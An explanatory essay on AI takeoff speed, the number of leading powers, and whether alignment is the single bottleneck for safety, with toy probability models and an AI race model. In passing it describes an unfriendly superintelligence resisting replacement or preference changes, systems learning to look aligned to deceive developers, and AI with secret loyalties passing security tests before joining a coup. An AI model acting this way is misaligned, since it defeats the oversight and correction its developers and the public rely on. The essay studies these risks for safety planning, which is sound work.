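# How takeoff speed and the number of leading powers affect whether one bottleneck dominates AI safety

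## What are takeoff speed, polarity and a bottleneck?

AI "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long it will last, how many companies, governments or AI systems will hold decisive power at the end of it, and what getting through it safely requires. Some think a safe takeoff depends almost entirely on alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Others think there are further requirements, such as avoiding war between the leading powers, and that failure at any of these requirements, including alignment, could ruin the outcome.

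The claim connecting these disagreements is that alignment may be the one problem that decides the outcome if takeoff is fast and leaves a single winner, while several problems may matter about equally if takeoff is slow and leaves many powers. Testing this claim requires fairly precise definitions of takeoff speed, the number of powers and "bottleneck", but the field has not agreed on how to define any of them.

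### Four measures of speed

The best-known measure of takeoff speed comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of rival usages, Bostrom measured the clock time from a roughly human-level system to one vastly more capable than all of present humanity's minds combined. He called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Later writers have mostly dropped the middle category and tend to call a takeoff of days to months fast and one of years to decades slow. A takeoff lasting a few years may therefore be "moderate" in Bostrom's terms but "slow" in a later writer's.

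Bostrom also explained what sets the pace of takeoff. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his book, puts his explanation as an equation in which the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make it smarter. When AI starts doing AI research, optimization power grows with each improvement. If recalcitrance does not rise as quickly, progress accelerates. Rapid acceleration of this kind is called an intelligence explosion.

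Both ends of the interval are hard to define. AI will probably overtake people in some domains long before others, so there may be no single moment at which it is "human-level". Some critics would rather judge the length of the interval by how much alignment work fits into it than by clock time. That seems closer to what matters for safety, but it is harder to measure.

*Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, defines takeoff speed by economic growth. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling happens first. Even a slow takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% in recent decades. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses historical estimates of world output to look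 for similar cases. It lists only two apparent cases of output doubling without an earlier doubling over four times as long. One falls between 4000 and 3000 BC and the other, less certainly, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. On these estimates, a fast takeoff would be the first such case in about five thousand years.

The test is simple, but a small difference in growth rate can change its result, as a toy model from *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* helps show. Suppose AI substitutes perfectly for human workers, human output stays fixed at 1, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01. The total then grew by a factor of 1.98 over those four years, just short of doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast. If AI output instead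 grows 2.9-fold a year, the preceding four years contain a full doubling and the takeoff counts as slow, even though nobody living through either takeoff would notice the difference.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measured takeoff to human-level AI by what AI could do, regardless of what firms and regulators then did with it. He counted the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the world economy, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. Davidson expected that if AI is aligned, its use would take around ten years to spread from 20% to over 95% of tasks, because of ordinary delays, resistance from workers and caution about handing over decisions. Misaligned AI might have its impact much more suddenly, once it could ignore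 those barriers.

The estimated length of the interval depends on which tasks are counted. In 2023, Davidson put the chance that it would last under a year at about 25%, assuming human-level AI arrives by 2100. The chance fell to about 10% when he counted tasks in AI research instead of tasks across the whole economy. He expected AI research to automate early, so AI would already be speeding up its own development by the time it could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work.

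In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra considers "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level ability across the board) and "superintelligence" too vague to define takeoff speed, and proposes measuring progress in physical technology instead. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft would make per calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. On the fast view, AI improves its own software to an extreme level within months, and then makes centuries of human progress in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop also needs automated factories and chip production, so the transformation takes years. On a third view, there is no takeoff, and research goes modestly faster or only keeps up its former pace.

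The four measures of takeoff speed can give very different results for the same case. In an invented example, a company's systems go from performing 20% of cognitive tasks to performing all of them in three years and reach superintelligence eight months later, all inside the company's own data centres. Davidson's measure gives three years, and Bostrom's gives eight months, a moderate takeoff. World output and physical technology have hardly changed, so there is nothing yet for Christiano's test or Cotra's yardstick to measure. Little economic change is therefore weak evidence of a slow takeoff in capability. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point to this gap between laboratory and economy in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked. They note that some people find such a case especially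 worrying because outsiders would see little until the company decided to deploy.

### Speed is separate from timing and from jumps

Takeoff speed is how quickly things change around and after the arrival of human-level AI, whereas "timelines" concern when it arrives. Someone can expect AGI very soon and still expect a gradual takeoff. Sarma and colleagues observe that even *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario with an early date for AGI, may be consistent with a gradual takeoff. Cotra illustrates the difference by giving the fast, slow and no-takeoff views the same starting date, in 2028.

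In practice, early AGI and fast takeoff are correlated. In Davidson's model, if training AGI takes much less computation than he assumed, AGI comes sooner and takeoff is also faster, with the chance that it takes less than a year rising from about 25% to about 40%. Loose definitions of AGI have the opposite effect. Cotra suspects that people with the very shortest timelines often mean a milder "AGI", which makes the time from there to superintelligence look longer than it would under a stricter definition.

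A takeoff can be fast without a discontinuity, which is an advance that puts some measure of progress well above where past trends pointed. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that it achieves in one step. Davidson's best guess was that AGI requires 10,000 times more "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) than AI that can do 20% of tasks. If effective compute grew smoothly at fivefold a year, crossing that gap would take a little under six years. At a hundredfold a year, which he thought possible, smooth growth would take two. Even with no jumps, he put about 15% on a takeoff shorter than a year. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also distinguishes speed from discontinuity, since debates about AI risk often conflate them.

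In a smooth takeoff, developers can test their safety methods on slightly weaker systems before the dangerous ones exist. They have time to learn from those tests only if takeoff is also slow enough.

### One power or several

Polarity is the number of actors that hold decisive AI power, with one in a unipolar outcome and several in a multipolar one. Power is decisive if it gives its holder what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination" (quoted by Katja Grace, 2014, in *Superintelligence 7*, another part of the reading guide).

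Whether an AI system gives its owner a decisive advantage depends on how capable its rivals' AI is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a very advanced system might give its owner a decisive advantage over competitors with today's AI, but not over competitors whose AI is only slightly behind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that a leader past a certain point could keep or widen its lead indefinitely.

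Authors differ on whether to count AI systems, companies or states when they describe polarity. The same world can be unipolar by one count and multipolar by another.

The number of AI systems can be a misleading guide to polarity. Grace imagines an AI whose copies are together far more capable than the rest of humanity but work for different owners all over society. No single actor commands the copies, so the AI has no decisive strategic advantage. Conversely, if a government ran dozens of quite different models under one command, the outcome would be unipolar.

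*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) counts companies, and disputes that the one with the largest training run will become the monopoly supplier of AGI. It argues that the market has become more distributed, partly because a government with only one capable supplier would have no leverage over it. That may be true of the market, but power could still be concentrated, since several competing suppliers can all answer to the same state. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) counts states. It warns that a state with a decisive advantage could end international "anarchy", in which no authority stands above governments, and replace it with a hierarchy.

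For safety questions, the most useful unit is probably whoever can decide how the strongest systems behave without anyone else's consent. Usually that will be a company's leadership or a government, but it could be an AI system if alignment fails badly enough.

Bostrom's broader term for such a world is a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine or even a universal, self-enforcing moral code. It could contain many different people and groups with their own aims. A unipolar world can therefore arise in other ways than by someone winning a race, and it need not be a dictatorship.

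Takeoff speed and polarity are separate variables, though writers have conflated them from early on. Christiano's essay opens by contrasting a breakthrough in a small group, which he labels "fast takeoff", with a continuous, distributed acceleration. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* includes scenarios by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in which AI develops without a discontinuity and one project still gets decisively ahead. Whether speed tends to determine the number of powers is an empirical question, so a definition should not assume an answer.

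### A simple model of bottlenecks

A necessary condition is something without which the transition fails, however well everything else goes. Suppose there are three: that alignment works, that whoever controls the strongest systems uses them tolerably, and that no catastrophic war breaks out on the way. If the conditions are independent, the chance of success is the product of the chances that each one holds:

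P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Raising one of these chances by a small amount d raises P by d times the product of the other two. That product is largest for the condition with the lowest chance. This condition is the bottleneck, meaning the one whose improvement would most raise the chance of a safe transition.

In a lopsided case, where the conditions have chances of 0.2, 0.95 and 0.95, the probability of success is about 0.18. Raising the weakest chance by five percentage points adds about 0.045, while the same increase in either of the others adds about 0.01, so a point on the bottleneck is worth nearly five times a point elsewhere. Solving the weak condition completely would raise the total to 0.90, while perfecting both of the others would raise it only to 0.2.

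In an even case, all three conditions have a probability of 0.6. The probability of success is about 0.22, a little higher than before, but raising any condition by 0.05 adds the same 0.018, so no bottleneck stands out. Solving one condition completely raises the total only to 0.36. Reaching 0.90 would require about 0.97 for all three.

The probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The model also compares improvements by percentage point without accounting for how much effort each point takes. If a condition other than the bottleneck is easier to improve, it could be the better one to work on.

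The more serious assumption is that the conditions are independent. The same competent institutions might secure all of them, or the same panic might wreck them all. Depending on how the conditions are correlated, the true chance of success could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6 in the even case, but must be between 0.10 and 0.20 in the lopsided case. So a very weak condition caps the chance of success however the others are correlated, but when several conditions are middling, the correlations matter as much as the individual chances.

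The claim to test is that a fast takeoff with one winner resembles the lopsided case, with alignment as the 0.2, and that a slow takeoff among many powers resembles the even case.

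## Why does a fast takeoff with one winner make alignment look like the whole problem?

In the lopsided case, war and the misuse of AI each have only a 5% chance of ruining the outcome. Those odds are optimistic for two such old problems, so anyone who thinks a fast takeoff resembles this case needs to justify them. The usual argument is that a fast takeoff produces one system far stronger than everything else, and its goals then determine what happens. On this view, diplomacy and good government can't help if those goals are bad, but if they are good, the system can deal with whatever problems remain. Alignment is therefore the only problem people have to solve without its help.

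MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call this the "all or nothing" view. They work at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They say the view is common among people who expect superintelligence, but they reject it. Its supporters often add that there will be little warning, so few people will work on alignment in time, and that there will be only one attempt.

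### How one system gets ahead of all the others

The oldest part of the argument is that AI could design better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good made this point in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints the passage in which he imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

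From the start, the hope of handing all remaining problems to machines came with the condition that people now call alignment. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good expected the machines to take on the hardest problems in science and to offer political and economic advice. He thought this help would be necessary because the machines would themselves cause unemployment and overpopulation. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would hold a summit and decide to merge.

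Good saw having a single machine as a policy goal, while Bostrom's *Superintelligence* presented it as a likely result of a fast takeoff. If the leading system improves quickly enough, it may gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone catches up, though how long a lead this takes is a separate question. Bostrom compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. He added that an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences.

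The economist Robin Hanson thinks such a takeoff is unlikely, but he carefully describes one in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017). A small team finds a big improvement to the architecture of its AI system. The improved system helps the team find several more, while the rest of the world, including other AI teams, improves much less. Within hours to months, the system is better than everyone else put together at some key task, such as stealing resources or making itself smarter, and in effect it takes over the world. "Foom" is a nickname for this kind of local explosion. Hanson stresses that it requires one initially small team to outgrow all the others combined, which is more than very smart machines arriving soon or the world economy growing much faster than it does today.

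In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes defends the view that takeoff will be fast, mostly without relying on feedback from AI research. He expects superintelligence to come from a kind of AI closer to the human brain's learning algorithm, and doesn't expect language models ever to reach it. He takes the brain as evidence that this algorithm is fairly simple, because its design has to fit in the genome and humans invented science and rockets with the same design that evolved on the savannah.

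Byrnes guesses that once an AI of this kind does anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of further research will take it to superintelligence. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, which envisages millions of person-years for the same gap. He thinks getting to superintelligence will take at most two calendar years, and that a single training run might be enough. In terms of Bostrom's equation, progress is fast because recalcitrance is low, whether or not optimization power rises.

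This is a minority position. Byrnes estimates that over 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. One reply to his essay argues that weaker and more expensive versions of any new kind of AI would come first, and that developers would combine them with language models, which would lengthen the takeoff.

Byrnes doubts that having weaker AI first would make the arrival of superintelligence less dangerous. He uses the term "free energy" for opportunities to gain power that nobody has yet taken, such as computer chips that nobody has hacked or secured, and people whom nobody has manipulated or taught to resist manipulation. The amount of free energy depends on how capable the searcher is. After mediocre AI systems have spent five years taking every opportunity they can find, a superintelligence could still find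 many more. He also thinks that dividing the rise to superintelligence into three or five steps would not help, because at least one step would still be large enough for the new AI to overpower everything that came before.

### What a single winner removes from the model

Once one system has a decisive lead, no rival power with comparable AI is left to fight a war against, and only one developer's alignment work has to succeed. The lack of rivals is the main reason for giving peace a 0.95 in the lopsided case.

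That figure is less reliable for the period before the winner emerges. A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage within months would have an unusually strong reason to attack while it still could. A high chance of peace therefore depends partly on takeoff being too quick and obscure for anyone outside the leading project to notice. If outsiders can see it coming, a fast takeoff could make an attack more likely than a slow one would.

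A decisive lead can also remove safeguards. Hanson compares AI systems to firms, cities and nations, which are already more powerful and, he says, smarter than most individuals, yet remain largely under control. A firm that harms others faces lawsuits, loses partners and makes political enemies. Outsiders rarely control organizations by approving their actions in advance or studying their motives in detail. Hanson sees no clear reason why such penalties should fail for AI in general, but after a foom, the rest of the world might be too weak to impose them. Safety would then depend more on whether the system started from a safe design.

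In the product model, let the first condition be that misaligned AI does not ruin the outcome, either because alignment works or because something else contains the damage. Suppose alignment has a 0.2 probability of working, and that when it fails, law, competition and other outside checks contain the damage half the time. The chance of meeting the condition is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, the same as in the even case. If one system outruns everybody, so that the outside checks never work, the chance falls to 0.2, as in the lopsided case, even though alignment is no harder than before.

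Hanson argued that if a foom might happen soon, it makes more sense for society at large to worry now about controlling AI. If a foom is improbable, most of the work can wait until people understand the systems better. The only other reason he saw for general concern was a wish to keep future generations under the tight control of the present one, and he did not think that was obviously worth pursuing. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued for waiting because people will know more about the problem later and resources spent on it now have other uses.

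Hanson, a critic of the fast takeoff view, agrees with its defenders that a foom would make the initial design decisive, so this is one of the firmer steps in the argument. They disagree about what follows if there is no foom. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply to Hanson, points to Christiano, who considers alignment work urgent even though he does not think a foom highly likely. Hanson's claim about a foom also covers only half of the all-or-nothing view. It implies that a bad initial design could be fatal, but leaves open whether a good one would solve the other problems.

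### One attempt and little warning

A single winner is more alarming if developers cannot try again after a failure. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that they cannot. Developers can learn a good deal from weak systems, but once a system is capable enough to kill everyone, a sufficiently bad mistake would leave nobody to learn from it. He calls the first attempt to align such a system the "first critical try". Yudkowsky does not think alignment is impossible in principle, and he expects that people would work out which ideas succeed if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

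He also thinks that weak systems may be poor guides to strong ones. Developers have to align a system while it is too weak to be dangerous, then rely on that alignment to hold when the system is far more capable and has options it never had in training. Some faults may not appear until then. One of his examples is a system that learns to look aligned to deceive its developers, which requires abilities that earlier systems lack.

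If each attempt at alignment has a 0.2 chance of working, ten independent attempts give a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89, that at least one succeeds, even if developers learn nothing from their failures. With only one attempt, the chance is 0.2. This difference explains why alignment might be the weakest condition, but it gives no reason to think the other conditions are strong.

Byrnes expects superintelligence to appear with little warning in a world much like today's, possibly while its developers are still testing it. He has little hope that AI systems of the new kind will help align their successors, because by the time they can do useful alignment research, they will find it much easier to invent superintelligence. People therefore have to do the work in advance, while the relevant technology looks obscure and unimportant. Few will be doing it then, so each additional researcher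 probably makes more difference than in a crowded field.

However, surprise leaves other problems neglected as well, so neglect alone is not a reason to prioritise alignment over them. If hardly anyone expects an intelligence explosion, few people are negotiating a treaty about it or deciding who may give orders to a superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that few decision-makers have understood that an intelligence explosion is possible, and they conclude that people should prepare more broadly.

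Byrnes also concentrates on technical work because he thinks governance would achieve little. He expects that training his new kind of AI could take as little as one consumer graphics chip. Tens of thousands of actors could then do it, and monitoring large data centres would help only slightly. On this view, governance drops out of the calculation because people can do little to improve it, even though it may be in a very bad state. Alignment would also be the place to put effort if governance had a 0.95 chance of going well, but the overall outlook would then be better.

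### Pivotal acts

One aligned system does not by itself stop someone else from building a misaligned one. Bostrom and Byrnes address this by assuming that the first superintelligence can suppress competitors if it chooses to. Yudkowsky puts more weight on what happens if it does not suppress them. He expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, followed by weaker and weaker actors. An agreement among all the big developers to hold back would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere.

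Yudkowsky's solution is what he calls a pivotal act, a large task that an AI carries out to prevent anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. The usual example is destroying all GPUs, the chips that run most advanced AI. He uses this example, which he does not advocate, as a slightly high estimate of how much power a pivotal act would need, partly because he thinks people would find every real candidate politically unacceptable.

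He denies that a weak system could perform such an act. An AI that improved public debate might be welcome, but it would not stop a rival company from destroying the world six months later. If an easy act were enough, people could already carry it out without AI. The developer therefore has to align a system powerful enough to be dangerous, and do so on the first critical try, rather than build only modest, safe systems.

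A pivotal act also brings back some of the conditions that a single winner was supposed to remove. If the first developer has to act to stop the others, somebody must decide to go ahead, set limits on what the system does, and decide what happens to the power afterwards. Other governments would very likely regard the destruction of their chips as an act of war, and might strike first if they expected it. The act would prevent a long series of alignment problems, one for each new developer, but it would create a severe political problem.

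Byrnes warns that even an AI that secured every data centre on Earth and then deleted itself would have a decisive strategic advantage while it did so, and would be a "terrifying single point of failure". He does not see how to avoid one. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Foom and Doom 1* replied that a single point of failure is also a single point of success, and that a world with hundreds of points of failure could be much worse. Whether it would be worse depends on the odds at each point. The even case, with three middling conditions, comes out slightly ahead of the lopsided one, so having fewer things to get right helps only if the remaining one is not too hard.

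### Can the other problems wait?

Alignment is special among the necessary conditions only if solving it also secures the others. A lasting peace, by contrast, would not align an AI. Alignment isn't special merely because nothing else matters if AI is misaligned, since the same is true of any necessary condition, such as avoiding a nuclear war that kills everyone. If solving alignment does secure the other conditions, then in the product model the chances of tolerable control and of peace are both close to 1 once alignment works, and the formula reduces to roughly P = p₁.

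This is the deferral premise, and it requires more of alignment than the earlier steps did. Yudkowsky sets a very low standard to show how far we are from meeting even that. He would accept a system that performs a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he would count any outcome with survivors as a success. A system that only just met this standard might be useless for settling disputes between states or drafting a constitution. Those tasks would require an adviser whose judgement and motives people could trust when they could not check its answers. So the probability of solving alignment well enough to avert extinction may be much higher than the probability of solving it well enough to make deferral safe.

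Even with the better kind of adviser, some problems should not be put off. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that many can be. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for drug candidates by hand today has limited value after that AI arrives. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology and on technologies that shape human preferences until later, since these will probably arrive late. But they identify three kinds of exception.

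**Some challenges will arrive before AI can help with them.** AI may be able to disrupt public debate before it can give good advice on how to protect it. More seriously, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people could use AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country or an AI company. Those people would then control superintelligence when it arrived, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than an AI takeover, because it will be easier for AI systems to take over on behalf of willing humans who already have some power than to do it alone.

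How much this exception matters depends on speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less, which could leave years when AI is useful to someone plotting a coup but not yet superintelligent. If AI goes from roughly human-level to superintelligent in a week, there is little time for a coup, and the people already running the leading project may end up in charge of everything without one.

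Some opportunities close early. Countries are now setting norms on autonomous weapons that could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and note that the last significant one lasted almost 60 years with little change. Treaties take years to negotiate, and political leaders and chief executives usually hold office for years. Superintelligence would not necessarily shorten either by much, so the people in office when a fast takeoff starts will probably still be in office when it ends.

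A faster takeoff gives institutions less time to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining the past century's technological change with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If takeoff took a few weeks, institutions could hardly respond, and society would have only the laws, agreements and office-holders in place at the start.

Their most interesting example is a deal that depends on nobody knowing who will win. The United States and China could agree in advance that whoever wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country has reason to prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them, because the first fifth is worth more to it than the last. For example, if value rises with the square root of a country's share, and having everything is worth 1, the guarantee is worth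 about 0.45 and the gamble 0.2. The countries would have to agree before the race ends, because afterwards the winner has nothing to gain by sharing.

This exception, too, is strongest when one power will win everything, which is the case where alignment is supposed to be the whole problem. But a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could break the agreement, and nobody could force it to comply. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a partial remedy. They suggest that a "model spec", a written statement of how an AI system should behave, could help countries reach treaties if they could verify that the system followed it. The promise would then be built into the system before anyone had won. That would require good alignment as well as good diplomacy, and a way to stop the winner from retraining the system afterwards.

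**Choices made now affect when and how people use superintelligent help.** An aligned superintelligence cannot improve a decision if the people making it don't consult it or aren't allowed to. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that civil servants doing sensitive work in Britain and the United States cannot easily use the most powerful public models. Governments could revise the rules that restrict this use and train their staff before an intelligence explosion. Once one is under way, getting help even a few months sooner might provide an enormous amount of useful AI labour at a critical time.

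How an AI adviser helps also matters. One might flatter a politician and help with any scheme that served their interests, while another might raise objections and refuse the worst requests. Both could be aligned in the narrow sense of doing what their developer intended. Early decisions about model specs could influence which kind people end up using. Decisions about access also matter, because if only the heads of a few companies could get AI advice, they would be harder to hold to account.

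Defenders of deferral can answer some of these objections. An aligned superintelligence might explain its advice well enough that even unprepared officials would follow it, and it might find new ways to speed up negotiations. But it could not bring back an opportunity that existed only while nobody knew who would win, and it would probably not overthrow its own operator. Both limits come from the political situation, so greater intelligence would not obviously remove them.

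### Who commands an aligned system?

A perfectly aligned system can still serve a dictator. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize a state today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and others, any of whom may refuse. AI that could replace those people would remove this long-standing check on power, and might allow a tiny group or even one person to stage a coup in an established democracy.

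They describe three ways this might happen. Military or political leaders could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into its systems, so that military robots, for instance, would pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. Or senior people could keep the best AI abilities in strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking for themselves until they were strong enough to take over. A fast takeoff with one winner makes the third way particularly likely, since one project's internal systems would be far ahead of anything others could use to detect or resist a plot.

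In two of these cases, the AI does what its operators intend. A system with a secret loyalty deceives its ordinary users but serves the person who designed the loyalty. Better methods for controlling an AI's goals could therefore make a coup easier. So the conditions in the product model are not independent, and progress on alignment might raise p₁ while lowering p₂, the chance of tolerable control.

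There are technical defences against a seizure of power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing systems for secret loyalties, enforcing rules against misuse and giving several parties access to the most capable models. Developers could also train models to refuse to help. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that somebody has to work out the details. For example, an AI might be instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the President, then receive a presidential order that may be unconstitutional. Its designers would need to have decided how confident it must be that an order is unconstitutional before refusing it.

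Some authors define alignment broadly enough to include all of this. That makes the single-bottleneck claim easier to defend. But the "one problem" would then include constitutional law, the internal rules of AI companies and the question of who may change a model's instructions, so technical researchers could not solve it on their own.

### When the other problems are secondary

Someone who believes in a single bottleneck can accept these exceptions but consider them secondary while alignment is unlikely, because who commands a superintelligence hardly matters if nobody can command it. Yudkowsky has no interest in what an AI should do about moral dilemmas until there is a significant chance that anyone will survive. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that the question of what to align AI with depends on being able to align it at all, but they deny that this makes the question unimportant.

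If alignment stays at 0.2 and peace at 0.95, but an aligned system has only a 0.6 chance of ending up in tolerable hands, the product model puts the overall chance of success at about 0.11. Raising alignment by five percentage points adds nearly 0.03, while raising the chance of tolerable control by the same amount adds just under 0.01. Alignment is therefore still clearly the bottleneck, but it is not the whole problem, because solving it completely would bring the total only to 0.57.

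In general, raising the chance of solving alignment by one percentage point is worth p₂/p₁ times as much as raising the chance of solving control by one point. Here the ratio is three, so work on control is the better choice only if a point there takes less than a third as much effort. That is possible, especially if alignment researchers have run out of promising ideas while a simple rule about who may retrain a company's best model would remove much of the danger. If the chance of solving alignment is only 0.01, the ratio is 60, and the reply becomes very hard to reject.

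The ratio falls as alignment improves, and reaches one when both conditions stand at 0.6. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who could make an AI less than roughly certain to kill everybody could probably get the chance below 5% with only slightly more effort. If he is right, alignment would go from nearly hopeless to nearly solved in a short time, and control would become the bottleneck, perhaps after takeoff had begun. By then it would be too late to negotiate a treaty while rivals still didn't know which of them would win, or to choose who ran the leading project. The reply is therefore sound for work that can start after alignment succeeds, but much weaker for work that must be finished before then.

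## What else must go right when takeoff is slow and developers are many?

Aligning the winner is a fairly clear plan for a fast takeoff with one winner. It is harder to say what to do first when takeoff is slow and there are many developers, because no single system decides the outcome for everyone. Problems that a winner could have solved, or that would never have come up, last for years. Developers may skimp on safety to keep up with each other. Aligned systems may lose ground to misaligned ones, or jointly cause harm that none of their owners intended. People may also lose influence as AI takes over their work.

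These problems are in addition to alignment, which many developers now have to get right instead of one. Somebody also has to protect the world from systems that a few developers fail to align or that criminals misuse.

### Developers must not cut safety to keep up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the standard model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone.

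A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners.

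In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so it gains εse/µ. Its loss is ε/n, because the extra risk matters only if it wins. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

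s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if that figure is above 1. Adding teams lowers safety because each one is less likely to win, so its own cuts are less likely to cause the disaster, while the advantage of cutting stays the same. Nobody in the model is indifferent to disaster. The teams take these risks even though a disaster is the worst outcome for all of them.

The danger increases when teams know more about each other. Suppose everyone knows every team's capability, enmity is 1, and the leader is ahead of the second team by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.2. The second team would then have almost a 20% chance of success, and it places no value on a rival's victory. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where the second team could overtake it only by taking no precautions. In general,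 the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so closer races are more dangerous.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ is 2, meaning that capability can vary by twice as much as the whole cost of complete safety:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
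|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but they make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

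Governments should not keep AI developers ignorant of each other's precautions. In the model, the harmful knowledge is about capability, whereas teams need to know about each other's precautions to enforce an agreement. With five teams, enmity at 1 and no knowledge of capability, each team has a one in five chance of winning and then a 40% chance of success, so its expected payoff is 0.08. If all five could bind themselves to complete safety, each team's expected payoff would be 0.2. Every team would gain from such an agreement, but each would also gain by secretly breaking it. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy about capability can hinder the trust that agreements need.

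The model has many racers, but the first AI ends the contest. In a slow takeoff with several lasting powers, the race would have many rounds, one for each generation of systems. Early rounds would probably be less dangerous, because people would still be able to learn from a failure. Even so, ten rounds with a 5% chance of irreversible disaster in each would carry a total risk of about 40%. If one aligned system had already won, there would be no more rounds and no rivals to keep up with.

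### The alignment tax matters in both worlds

The alignment tax is the extra time, extra money or lost performance that building a system safely requires. In the race model, complete safety lowers a team's score by one unit. Halving that loss with better methods would have the same effect as doubling µ. For five teams with enmity at 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20% if no team knew any team's capability, and from 67% to 45% if they all knew every team's capability. Technical research can therefore make a race less dangerous even if the teams trust each other no more than before.

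In a fast takeoff with one winner, a low alignment tax helps because some projects will accept the tax and others won't, and one that does has to finish first. A project with a six-month lead can spend up to six months on extra safety work without being overtaken. Once it has won, it doesn't matter how high a tax its rivals would have accepted.

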